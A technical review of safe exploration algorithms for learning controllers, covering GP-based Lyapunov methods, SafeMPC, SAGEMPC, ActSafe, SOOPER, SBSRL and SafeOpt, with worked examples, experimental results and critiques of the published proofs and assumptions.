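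In the idealised algorithm, the agent repeatedly finds the policy with the largest certifiable level set, tries the permitted action about which it is most uncertain, and updates the GP. The new data let it certify a larger region, where it can then collect more data. The 2026 method of Yang and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the same feedback loop but needs no Lyapunov function.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true one and no experiment takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner would. This ideal learner is restricted to the same grid, Lyapunov function and Lipschitz constants, and knows the next value of v to within ε wherever it has been. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the number of state-action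 pairs on the grid. The printed theorem divides by L_v² where its proof multiplies by it, so for L_v = 2 it understates the number of measurements by a factor of at least 16. This error affects the promised speed of learning but not safety.

A more practical objection is that the proof assumes the agent can measure at any state in the certified region. A policy that always pulls the pole upright may never pass through most states near the edge, so someone would have to place the pole there by hand, at the right speed, before each experiment. The paper notes that unreachable states limit any exploration scheme in practice.

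### A pendulum that never fell

Finding the policy with the largest region is intractable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a version that adjusts a neural-network policy to reduce cost, with a penalty for states where v might not fall enough, and then calculates the region for the resulting policy. If the region has shrunk, the agent can go back to the previous policy. This version no longer guarantees full exploration, but the agent still collects data only inside a certified region.

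The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction, so the policy based on it pushed too weakly and had only a small region of attraction. The pendulum never fell in the experiment, and after 50 measurements the certified region was much larger but still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also controlled the pendulum far better.

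The experiment used β = 2, which gives confidence intervals that hold for each state separately rather than for all states jointly. SafeOpt often tried unsafe inputs with the same multiplier, so one successful run is weak evidence for the joint guarantee. The run is better evidence that a seriously wrong prior model can be good enough to start from if it is roughly right near the target.

### Planning a way back at every step

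The grid is the main obstacle for larger systems. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid it in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) by checking only the states the system might reach in the next few steps. In model predictive control, a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. Their version, SafeMPC, accepts a plan only if it ends in a terminal set of states, from which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

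The agent knows its current state but not exactly where its actions will lead, so it plans with sets of possible states. Each set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose size and shape a computer can update with simple formulas. One step of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Replace the prior model with its linear approximation at the centre of the current ellipsoid, and use this to move and stretch the ellipsoid.
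2. Enlarge the result by the GP's error bound βσ at the centre.
3. Enlarge it again to cover states away from the centre, where the linear approximation is less accurate and the unknown error e may differ. Lipschitz constants limit both effects.
4. Enclose everything in a new ellipsoid.

After T steps, the last ellipsoid must lie entirely inside the terminal set, and every earlier one must satisfy the constraints.

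These sets can grow quickly over several steps, like any error bound that the agent carries forward. The system x′ = 1.5x + a again serves as an example, with a GP error bound of 0.02 and an unknown error e that changes by at most 0.1 per unit. If the agent fixes its actions in advance, its uncertainty after four steps is 0.19 in either direction. Koller and colleagues instead plan with feedback, so that each action includes a correction for how far the system has drifted from the centre of the set. If the correction applies one unit of action against each unit of drift, the uncertainty after four steps is 0.05.

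If the agent fails to find an acceptable plan at some step, it continues with its previous plan, which ends in the terminal set, and then switches to the backup controller. It therefore does not need a guarantee that a new plan will exist. If the error bounds hold and the backup controller works throughout the terminal set, the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

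### What the terminal set has to contain

SafeMPC needs neither a Lyapunov function nor a grid. But a plan of T steps covers only those steps, so the terminal set has to supply all the knowledge about long-run safety. The designer has to know that, from every state in this set, the backup controller will keep the real system within its limits forever, even though part of the real dynamics is unknown. In the example of a self-driving car, the set might contain states near the centre of the lane, from which a simple controller can hold the car steady.

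Berkenkamp's grid check could provide such a set. The agent would need a grid only for a small region around the target, and could use plans to go outside it. It would still need the initial stable policy, and the two methods' probabilities of failure would add up.

Koller and colleagues built the backup controllers for their experiments from the linearised equations of the true systems. For the pendulum, they also took the terminal set from the true region of attraction. Their results therefore show what the method can do with a correct terminal set, but they don't test how well a designer could find one without knowing the true dynamics.

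In the pendulum experiments, the agent tried to learn as much as possible about the dynamics while always keeping a way back to the terminal set. When it planned only one step ahead (T = 1), it could go only one step outside that set and soon had little left to learn. T = 4 worked best. With T = 5, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit inside the terminal set, which made the agent too cautious, especially early on. Longer plans become feasible as the model improves, so the researchers suggest adjusting T during learning.

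A short plan is enough for safety, but good performance may require looking further ahead. A driver can plan how to brake over a few seconds but needs a longer view to choose the best line through a bend. Choosing the best action first and then replacing it with the nearest safe one can work badly. Suppose an agent stands at 0 on a line of whole numbers and can move one step either way or stay put. The largest reward is at −1, which is forbidden, and a smaller one is at 1. The agent tries to go left, but the nearest safe action is to stay put, so it stays at 0 forever. SafeMPC avoids this by making two plans with the same first action, a short one that guarantees a way back to the safe region and a longer one that estimates performance.

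The researchers also had a simulated cart carry an upright pole to a point 0.4 metres from the end of its rail. They compared SafeMPC (T = 2) to a controller that allowed for uncertainty in its long plan but had no separate return plan. Each entry in the table covers 48 runs, and the costs are averages over the successful runs in the final episode.

| Steps in the long plan | Failures, no way back | Failures, SafeMPC | Cost, no way back | Cost, SafeMPC |
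|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With a 15-step plan, SafeMPC's control cost was only slightly higher than its rival's. With 10 steps it was four times as high, so having a way back to the safe region does not make up for too short a planning horizon. The rival seems to have failed with 5 steps because it did not plan far enough ahead to detect danger, and with 15 because it sometimes found no acceptable plan and had no fallback. Even if the 48 runs were independent, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. As in the 2017 experiment, β was 2.

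### A terminal set that grows

SafeMPC's terminal set does not change as the agent learns, so the agent can never go further than T steps from it. SAGEMPC, the algorithm in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, removes this limit by relaxing the need for a fixed terminal set. It also relaxes the need for a grid, but it assumes that the designer knows the dynamics exactly and that only the location of the hazards is unknown.

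A car can stop almost anywhere, so SAGEMPC can let a plan end in any state where the car is at rest in a place it has certified as free of obstacles. This terminal set grows as the car explores. The car needs only room to brake, not a route back to where it started, so the researchers could plan with 25 steps, compared with 80 for a simpler robot that had to return to one fixed stopping point.

The proof allows the terminal sets to grow but never shrink. It also requires that a controller can keep the vehicle inside them and that the vehicle can travel safely between any two of their states within a fixed time. Sets of resting states meet these conditions if they are connected and the vehicle is locally controllable, which roughly means that small changes to its controls can steer it to any nearby state. Cars, wheeled robots and drones are generally locally controllable.

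A pendulum that can only turn anticlockwise can stay safe by keeping its distance from an obstacle, but no algorithm could guarantee that it explores everything up to the obstacle's edge. To learn about the obstacle, the pendulum would have to come close, and by the time it detected the obstacle it could not turn back. The guarantee of full exploration therefore excludes systems of this kind.

SAGEMPC also saves time by planning its next measurement from its current position. It returns to the terminal set only if it cannot reach an informative place from that position, which rarely happened in the simulations. If its goal turns out to be unsafe, it settles at the best place that it can safely reach and return from.

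The simpler robot completed 40 simulated runs of each of two tasks without a violation. In one task it explored everything it safely could, and in the other it got as close to its goal as was safe. The car also stayed safe in all three of its environments. It reached its goal in two, and in the third, where the goal was unsafe, it stopped at the best place it could safely reach. In the hardest environment, where a large obstacle stood between the car and its goal, the car took 146 measurements and needed at most 0.26 seconds to compute a plan.

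The simpler robot's environments used safety functions drawn at random from a GP, so the prior matched them unusually well. The error bounds were about 1.7 standard deviations wide, much narrower than the theory requires. The experiments support the planning method but give little evidence of how it would perform with a badly chosen kernel.

### Random disturbances and no prior model

Koller and colleagues exclude random disturbances, such as gusts of wind hitting a drone, because it is difficult to design a backup controller and a terminal set that would withstand them. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows such disturbances and requires no prior model, Lyapunov function or terminal set.

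The agent chooses from a family of controls, each described by a short list of numbers θ, and decides how long to run each one. It runs the same control several times and records the system's state at a time t. From these runs it estimates the probability distribution of the state at that time, and hence the probability that the system is safe. A kernel then extends the estimate to other controls and times, with an error bound. The agent next tries the control and time it is most uncertain about, among those for which the lower bound on the probability of safety stays at or above 1 − ε for the whole run.

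The agent has to start every run from the same conditions, so the designer must also identify at least one control that, with high probability, brings the system to a state from which it can be reset. This is often easy for a drone during training. It may be possible for a chemical reactor only early in a batch, before irreversible reactions start, and it may be impossible for a rover in a crater.

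The designer also has to supply at least one safe control, but this requirement can be very weak. If the system starts in a safe state, every control is safe for a run of zero seconds, so the agent can begin with very short runs and gradually lengthen them. Safety then depends heavily on how fast the probabilities can change with time and with θ. Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that the state's distribution varies smoothly, and they need upper limits on the RKHS norms of the functions that give the probability of safety and the probability that a reset is possible. If the true norms are unknown, they suggest choosing high values, which slows exploration but keeps it safe. A value that is too low could lead the agent to extend a run until it becomes unsafe.

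The safety requirement applies to each moment separately, so with ε at 1%, a control that meets it could still break the constraint at some point in far more than 1% of runs.

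## Certifying whole policies from a simulator, old data or a cautious controller

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trained policies with 750,000 parameters to steer simulated robots from camera images. Such a robot has too many possible states to put on a grid, and SafeOpt can tune only a handful of parameters, so ActSafe certifies each policy as a whole. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a budget d, and the agent may run only safe policies, from the first episode on. Two later algorithms share this aim: SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, which discounts later costs, and SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), by Vignola and colleagues.

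The agent can estimate a policy's expected cost by simulating the policy many times, however complicated it is. The expected cost can also stay within its budget when disturbances are normally distributed, even though they will occasionally push the system past any fixed limit.

In exchange, the designer has to accept some bad episodes, as with any limit on expected cost. Costs cannot be negative, so if the average is within the budget, at most one episode in ten can have a cost of ten times the budget or more. In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, each step a robot spends in a hazard zone has a cost of 1, and As and colleagues set a budget of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. Up to one episode in ten could therefore include 250 or more steps in hazard zones. A smaller δ would not change this bound, because δ limits only the chance that the agent ever runs a policy whose average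 cost is over budget.

A budget of zero is much stricter, since the average cost can be zero only if practically no episode has any cost. In a pendulum task with a speed limit, As and colleagues set the budget to zero.

### What the designer must supply

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | At least one with expected cost at most d | One cautious policy that is within budget under every initially plausible model | At least one with expected cost at most d − Δ under every initially plausible model |
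| Model | A calibrated model, from a kernel and a norm bound B on the dynamics | An initial model with an error bound, plus a kernel and a norm bound B on the dynamics | A prior mean, a kernel and a norm bound B on the error of the prior mean |
| Lipschitz constants | For the dynamics and the cost | For the dynamics, the reward and the cost | For the prior mean and kernel, needed only to guarantee good final performance |
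| Promise about performance | A nearly optimal final policy among those it can safely reach | Low total regret over all episodes | A nearly optimal final policy among those it can safely reach |

All three analyses also assume normally distributed noise of known size, and someone or something has to reset the system after each episode.

SOOPER also requires that, with high probability, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best safe policy's from every state, not just the usual starting states. For example, a cautious policy that always takes wide roads slowly may be safe from the start of the route but poor at recovering from a skid, and it has to cope with skids if the learned policy can cause them.

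SBSRL does not need the designer to specify a safe policy. Liu and colleagues found that an agent cannot avoid early violations if it knows only that a safe policy exists, but their agent had no model it could use to identify one. In SBSRL, some policy is safe under every initial model, so in principle the agent can compute it before its first episode.

When SBSRL uses a simulator as its prior mean, B limits both the size of the simulator's error and how abruptly that error can change. If the simulator makes a car slightly too heavy, its error varies smoothly with speed and throttle, so a small B may cover it. If it leaves out a patch of ice, B may need to be much larger, even if the simulator's largest error is no bigger. SOOPER instead lets the designer state the gap between the simulator and reality separately for each state and action, but the proof still requires a norm bound on the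 dynamics.

### From an error in the dynamics to an error in cost

To certify a policy, the agent needs a bound on how much an error in its model could change the policy's expected cost. If the dynamics are only assumed to satisfy a Lipschitz bound, prediction errors can grow exponentially over an episode. The three algorithms rely on a result for normally distributed noise that avoids this exponential growth.

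Suppose two models predict next states that differ by e, and the same kind of noise, with standard deviation σ, affects both. If e is much smaller than σ, the two distributions of the next state mostly overlap, so it makes little difference which model is right. The expected cost of the rest of the episode changes by at most e/σ times the highest possible remaining cost. In an episode of T steps that each cost at most C, the total change is therefore at most

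T²Ce/σ.

This bound grows with the square of the episode's length, not exponentially, but it also grows as the noise gets smaller, because the two distributions then overlap less. With T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a model error of 0.001 gives a bound of 100, which is the highest cost an episode could have anyway. To keep the bound below 5, the error must be below 0.00005, which is 2,000 times smaller than the noise.

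Vignola and colleagues note that their analysis could cover other kinds of noise if the dynamics, costs, rewards and policies were Lipschitz continuous, but that the number of episodes required would then grow exponentially with T.

### ActSafe: explore first, then earn reward

ActSafe works much like SafeOpt, with whole policies in place of single inputs:

1. For each policy in its safe set, the agent finds the highest expected cost under any plausible model. This is the policy's pessimistic cost.
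2. It adds a new policy if the pessimistic cost of some safe policy, plus a bound D on how much the two policies' costs can differ, is at most d.
3. From the safe set, it runs the policy that it expects to pass through the states and actions where its model is most uncertain. It ignores the reward at this stage.
4. It updates the model and repeats these steps for a set number of episodes. It then switches to the safe policy with the best guaranteed reward.

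As in SafeOpt, the seed needs some slack, or step 2 can never add anything. Even with slack, the rule is extremely cautious. Suppose T = 100, σ = 0.1, the Lipschitz constants and the maximum cost per step are all 1, and two policies' actions always differ by η. Then D = 100,100η. If a safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 20 and the budget is 25, the agent can add only policies whose actions differ from that policy's by less than about 0.00005.

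As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is hard to evaluate for continuous states and actions. Their practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the budget. This is still safe if the real dynamics are among the plausible models. A policy can pass the new test without being close to any policy in the seed, so the resulting set is not always a subset of the original safe set, although they describe it as one. Accepting such policies could be an advantage, because an agent with a good enough model could cross the kind of gap that stops SafeOpt. But this version no longer uses the designer's assurance that the seed is safe, so the initial model has to certify at least one policy, much as in SBSRL.

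The theorem's upper bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling T multiplies the bound by 64 or more. The theorem also omits a division by σ⁴ that the proof includes. With σ = 0.1, this omission makes the stated bound too low by a factor of at least 10,000. It affects the guaranteed speed of learning but not safety.

### SOOPER: a cautious policy in reserve

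An agent that runs ActSafe may perform very badly while it explores. SOOPER tries to earn reward from the start and keeps its cautious policy as a backup:

1. Before each action, the agent estimates the expected cost of taking that action and following the backup policy from then on. It simulates this with its average model and adds a penalty at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty.
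2. It adds the costs already incurred in the episode. If the total is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup policy for the rest of the episode.
3. After the episode, it updates the model and trains its own policy in simulation. A simulated episode ends wherever the agent would have handed over control, with a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the backup policy would have earned from there.
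4. The agent also receives a bonus in simulation for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

Suppose the budget is 15 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6. It predicts that taking an action and then following the backup policy will add a cost of 5, and the penalty is 3. The total is 14, so it takes the action. If it has incurred a cost of 8 when it next checks, and the other numbers are the same, the total is 16 and the backup policy takes over.

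The final reward in step 3 teaches the agent to avoid handovers that reduce its total reward. If a fast route earns 4 before the handover and the backup policy would earn 3 more, that route is worth 7 in simulation, so a slower route that earns 8 without a handover is better. Standard reinforcement-learning methods can train the policy because training doesn't require solving a constrained problem. When Wendl and colleagues removed the ending in step 3 in one experiment, the agent kept triggering the backup policy because nothing in its training discouraged it.

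They prove a bound on total regret that grows as the square root of the number of episodes times a power of the information gain. The bound therefore covers performance during learning as well as at the end.

The penalty must be large enough to cover the worst plausible model. According to the theorem, the agent should multiply its uncertainty by

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m)β/σ,

where m is the number of state coordinates and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a bound on the kernel. For γ = 0.99, m = 4, C̄ = 1, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, this is 99 × 3 × 20, or about 5,900.

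With γ = 0.99, the discount weights in a long episode add up to 100. With the theorem's factor, an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add about 590 to the predicted cost. To fit within a budget of 25, even a policy with no costs would need an average uncertainty below about 0.00004. If a GP had to learn each state and action separately, this would take more than 20 million readings of each. An agent that used this factor would hardly ever run its learned policy.

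The experiments used neural networks, which have no norm bound from which to calculate β, so λ has to be tuned. Wendl and colleagues tried a range of values on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Higher values kept the cost within budget more reliably but made performance somewhat worse.

### How a safe-looking switch can exceed the budget

SOOPER's safety proof has a gap that does not depend on the size of the penalty factor. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent knows the dynamics exactly, so there is no penalty. Its first action leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the backup policy incurs no further cost, or to a bad state, from which every policy incurs a cost of 1.8. The expected cost is 0.9, which is below the budget, so the agent takes the action.

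From the bad state, the agent hands over control and the episode costs 1.8. From the good state, it has its whole budget left, so the rule lets it take another action with an expected cost of 0.95. The average cost is (1.8 + 0.95)/2, or about 1.38, which is over budget even though the agent followed the rule.

The proof bounds the cost of a handover by its average over all possible next states, but the agent hands over only after the bad ones. After the good ones, it uses up the margin it has gained. Normally distributed noise can produce the same effect if costs rise steeply enough between good and bad states. The effect is small when the agent can predict the result of each action almost exactly, because the cost of a handover then barely changes between checks.

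A modified rule would close the gap by having the agent add up how much each action raises the expected cost compared with an immediate handover, and keep the total within the budget that the backup policy leaves unused. If the backup policy would have incurred no cost from the start, the first action uses up 0.9 of the budget in either case, and only 0.1 remains for the second. The agent would have to refuse the second action, and the average cost would be 0.9.

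### SBSRL: test each policy in many sampled worlds

SBSRL checks the whole policy before each episode, so it does not have this problem. It replaces the worst plausible model with a finite number of random ones:

1. Before learning, the agent draws M functions from a GP centred on the simulator's predictions. Each function is a complete description of how the world might behave.
2. It looks for the policy with the highest reward in its average model whose expected cost is at most d − τ in all M worlds. The policy must also pass through enough uncertainty to teach the agent something.
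3. It runs the policy, updates the GP and adjusts any sampled function that has strayed outside the new error bounds, so that it lies just within them.
4. When no safe policy would be informative enough, it drops the requirement to learn and returns the safe policy with the highest reward.

The second requirement in step 2 replaces SOOPER's bonus. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative, the agent simply runs it.

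Safety depends on at least one sampled function being within a distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere. The tightening τ = ζ√m · T²C/σ covers the remaining difference, and is the earlier bound adjusted for m coordinates. τ must be smaller than the slack Δ, or the policies the designer knows to be safe might fail the test. A safe policy with little slack therefore requires a small ζ, which takes more samples.

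The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Let e^(−φ) be the probability that one coordinate of a random function stays within ζ of the simulator's prediction everywhere. Vignola and colleagues call φ the small-ball exponent. The probability of staying equally close to a real function that differs from the simulator by a norm of up to B may be lower, but by no more than a factor of e^(−B²/2). For all m coordinates together, each sample therefore succeeds with a probability of at least

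p = e^(−m(B²/2 + φ)).

All M samples fail with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this below δ, the agent needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.01 and φ = 3, the required numbers are roughly:

| Norm bound B | One coordinate | Two coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 680 | 101,000 |
| 4 | 276,000 | 16.5 billion |

These numbers are optimistic. If φ = 3, about 5% of random functions stay within ζ of the simulator's prediction. For the 100-step episode considered earlier, with one coordinate and a tightening of 5, ζ would have to be 0.00005, and far fewer functions would stay that close. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

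With at least as many samples as the formula requires, every policy the agent runs is within budget with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Unlike many sampling methods, this one does not require the real dynamics to be a random draw from the GP. The guarantee of good final performance covers only policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of safe policies.

### Experiments with Gaussian processes

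As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with GPs on a pendulum and a pole attached to a cart. The agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with the average model, ignoring its uncertainty, broke the constraints, as did OPAX, an exploration method that does not consider safety. Because of its caution, ActSafe earned less reward afterwards than the other two.

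Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same two systems, five times each, with M = 30. It stayed within budget and performed close to the best possible, while a version that checked the constraint only in the average model exceeded the budget on both. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

Thirty samples are far too few for the theorem. With δ = 0.01, they would be enough only if m(B²/2 + φ) were at most about 1.95, which is impossible for B = 2 even with one coordinate. In the main experiments, the agent also drew a new random error at each simulated step instead of using fixed functions. This is faster to compute, but the proof does not cover it.

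A separate comparison did use fixed functions, as the theory requires. The agent again had no violations, and its reward was about the same on the cart and slightly lower on the pendulum. When the agent drew new functions from the updated GP before each episode, it exceeded the cart's budget of 1.5 by an average of 0.006 in the worst episode. In all these experiments, the planner penalised violations instead of ruling them out, which might also explain this small excess.

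### Neural networks without the proofs

GPs become too slow with large amounts of data and are hard to use with camera images. For larger tasks, all three groups replaced the GP with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained to predict the same quantities. The agent uses disagreement between the networks as a measure of its uncertainty.

The proofs do not cover these versions. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. If the data only show a car driving on dry roads, the networks may all predict that it will grip equally well on ice. Vignola and colleagues say that their neural version is a heuristic and that the GP theorems do not apply to it. They used five networks, and nothing guarantees that any of them is close to the real dynamics.

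An untrained network also contains no useful prior knowledge, so the agent must get it elsewhere. In the main image-based experiments with ActSafe, the agent collected data for 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the training) before the safety requirement applied. The ActSafe paper suggests that a real robot could collect such data under supervision.

The main benchmark results were as follows:

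| Method and tasks | Source of prior knowledge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, Safety-Gym from images | 200,000 steps without a safety requirement | LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag | Much less violation than the other methods, but slightly less reward than LAMBDA |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | A cautious policy trained with different physics | SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method | Within budget on all five, with at least as much reward as any other method that was also within budget |
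| SBSRL, five simulated tasks | Old data from a weaker and possibly unsafe policy | SOOPER and MBPO | Within budget throughout, with more reward than the other methods that were also safe |

Most of the other methods are designed to satisfy the constraint but do not guarantee it during learning. SAILR also has a backup policy. MBPO ignores model uncertainty in its safety estimates. For SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models on the old data and ran each one five times, so the result does not depend on one lucky start.

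Here too, "within budget" refers to the average cost. As and colleagues averaged the cost over 50 episodes at each evaluation, and Wendl and colleagues generally used 128. Some episodes may have far exceeded the budget.

ActSafe broke the constraint once in a harder set of navigation tasks, where the robot received little or no reward until it was near its goal. In another test, As and colleagues let the agent practise in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then changed the strength of the motors and the damping of the floor. The agent consistently stayed safe only when it allowed for uncertainty, and this allowance sometimes reduced its reward.

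A cautious policy can also speed up learning. Wendl and colleagues trained a policy to move a robot to a goal, then halved the goal's size. SOOPER still learned the new task quickly. An agent that started from the same policy but used a simple braking controller as its backup was safe but slower, because braking doesn't bring the robot closer to the goal. Agents that learned from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes.

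### A race car among tyres

Wendl and colleagues also ran SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. In five training runs, the car stayed within its budget and ended with roughly twice that policy's reward. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a cautious policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving (about ten minutes), and the car again improved while staying within budget.

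Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL on the same kind of car. They first trained the networks on 25,000 steps collected with a safe but mediocre policy. The agent then learned on the real car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The safety constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions to 15, which allowed the car to brush against a tyre but not to hit one hard. The car stayed within this limit and earned more reward than it had at the start. A version that used only the networks' average prediction of this energy loss lost more energy in collisions during training.

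The reported costs are averages over three runs. If two runs had no collisions in a given episode and the third had a crash costing 40, the average would be about 13, which is within the budget of 15. The results are good evidence that the method can improve a real controller while keeping its average cost low, but they cannot rule out an occasional hard crash.

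## Finding and limiting errors in the supplied assumptions

In simulations with an invented safety function, researchers know the true function and can repeat a run thousands of times. They can therefore measure how often a method fails and check whether it succeeded because its assumptions were right, which a few runs on a real race car can't show. Fiedler and colleagues ran such simulations in their 2024 study of SafeOpt, first with correct assumptions and then with wrong ones.

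### Testing the multiplier and the norm bound

Published implementations of SafeOpt have replaced the formula for the confidence multiplier β with a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Engineers can't tune this constant by trial and error on the real machine, because a wrong value could cause an accident that the constant is meant to prevent.

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with inputs from −2 to 2. Each function had an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings, fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each data set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, the function went outside this range at some input in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

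The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible value for that average (about 4,450). The bounds must therefore have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. The set-up may partly explain this. According to the paper, the readings came only from inputs between 0 and 1. Far from the data, the GP's interval runs from −2 to 2, so a function that leaves this range there breaks the bound in every data set.

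A wrong error bound does harm only where the agent relies on it, so the researchers also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value. They ran the version with a valid formula for β, which they called Real-β-SafeOpt, with three values of the norm bound B. With δ set to 0.01, this version should break the constraint in at most 1% of runs. They also ran LoSBO, which uses only L and a noise limit for safety, on the same functions.

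| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
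| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is 0% at the safety threshold and 100% at the function's maximum. Every run began in the safe interval around the maximum, so even an agent that never moved could score well.

The 2,862 failures in 10,000 runs with β = 2 come from the worst function. The average over functions is much lower, but an engineer with a single robot doesn't know whether its safety function is one with a high failure rate. With B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function broke the constraint, but the average was 0.859%, below the promised 1%, so a test that only averaged over functions would have missed the error. The guarantee covers every function that satisfies the norm bound, and the same formula with the correct B produced no violations, so the low B must have caused these.

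Many people have used SafeOpt successfully with a constant β. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that such versions are cautious but not strictly safe, which may be enough for a robot that can withstand a few crashes.

### Why B is hard to know

The table is a reason to choose a high B, but the agent then has trouble getting started. Its error bound at the seed is at least B times the standard deviation there. With a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation after one reading is about 0.1, so the error bound is at least 1 if B = 10 and at least 2 if B = 20. After 20 readings at the seed, these minimums are still 0.22 and 0.45. The agent can't certify anything new until the seed's safety margin exceeds the error bound. Even with the correct B, 30% of runs never got started.

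The engineer therefore needs a B only slightly above the true norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to get one from engineering knowledge. For many kernels, the norm sums the function's frequency content, with more weight on high frequencies, but an engineer can't tell from this whether a particular robot's norm is 5 or 50, or even which values of B would be very cautious.

Data alone give only a lower limit, the norm of the simplest function that fits the readings.

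Recent methods still require the designer to supply the norm bound B. Vignola and colleagues assume it is known, as does *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025). *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of measurement noise but also requires the bound.

### When the kernel is wrong

B also depends on the kernel, and with the wrong kernel there may be no valid B at all. Suppose the true safety function is a single bump, exp(−x²/2), which has a norm of 1 under the squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. If the designer assumes a different length scale ℓ, the squared norm of the same bump becomes 1/(ℓ√(2 − ℓ²)), which gives these values:

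| Assumed length scale | Norm of the bump |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 |
| 1.42 or more | infinite |

A length scale that is too short increases the function's norm but keeps it finite, but one that is 42% too long puts the function outside the assumed space, so the guarantee does not apply for any B.

A wrong length scale is less serious with Matérn kernels, because it changes a function's norm but not whether that norm is finite. Still, with the Matérn-3/2 kernel, a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to 8.

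Fiedler and colleagues tested an error of this size with Matérn kernels. They report that Real-β-SafeOpt broke the constraint in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the promised 1%. A length scale five times too short hurt performance even more, and the paper doesn't mention any violations in that case.

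In another test, the researchers generated functions with a Matérn-3/2 kernel but gave the GP a squared-exponential kernel with the same length scale. Performance hardly changed, and they suspect that the length scale matters more than the choice between these two kernels. But the functions in this test had no finite norm under the GP's kernel, so the good performance was not guaranteed.

Researchers disagree about how restrictive it is to assume that the true function lies in the kernel's space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, by Tokmak and colleagues, treats the assumption as generally mild, because functions in the space of many common kernels can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. Fiedler and colleagues consider it much more restrictive. Their view seems right for a designer who has to supply a bound on the function's norm, because the norm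 of the approximating function may grow without limit as the approximation improves.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues replace the guess for B with an estimate that the agent updates before each trial:

1. The agent generates 1,000 random functions that fit its readings so far. Each is a sum of about 500 copies of the kernel, most with random positions and heights.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and discards the largest, almost 80 of them with the paper's settings.
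3. It takes the largest remaining norm as B, or a higher value if a neural network trained on artificial examples suggests one. If an earlier estimate was lower than the result, it keeps the earlier one.

On the last point, the printed pseudocode reverses the comparison used in the proof, so B would never change from its infinite starting value. Programmers should follow the proof instead.

With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that B is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. In that case, since δ is 0.01, the agent stays safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. For a stronger guarantee, the agent has to discard fewer functions, which raises B and makes the agent more cautious.

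The paper extends this guarantee from one trial to all trials, relying partly on the estimates never rising. This step deserves careful checking because each new estimate adds to the chance that at least one is too low, and the agent keeps the lowest.

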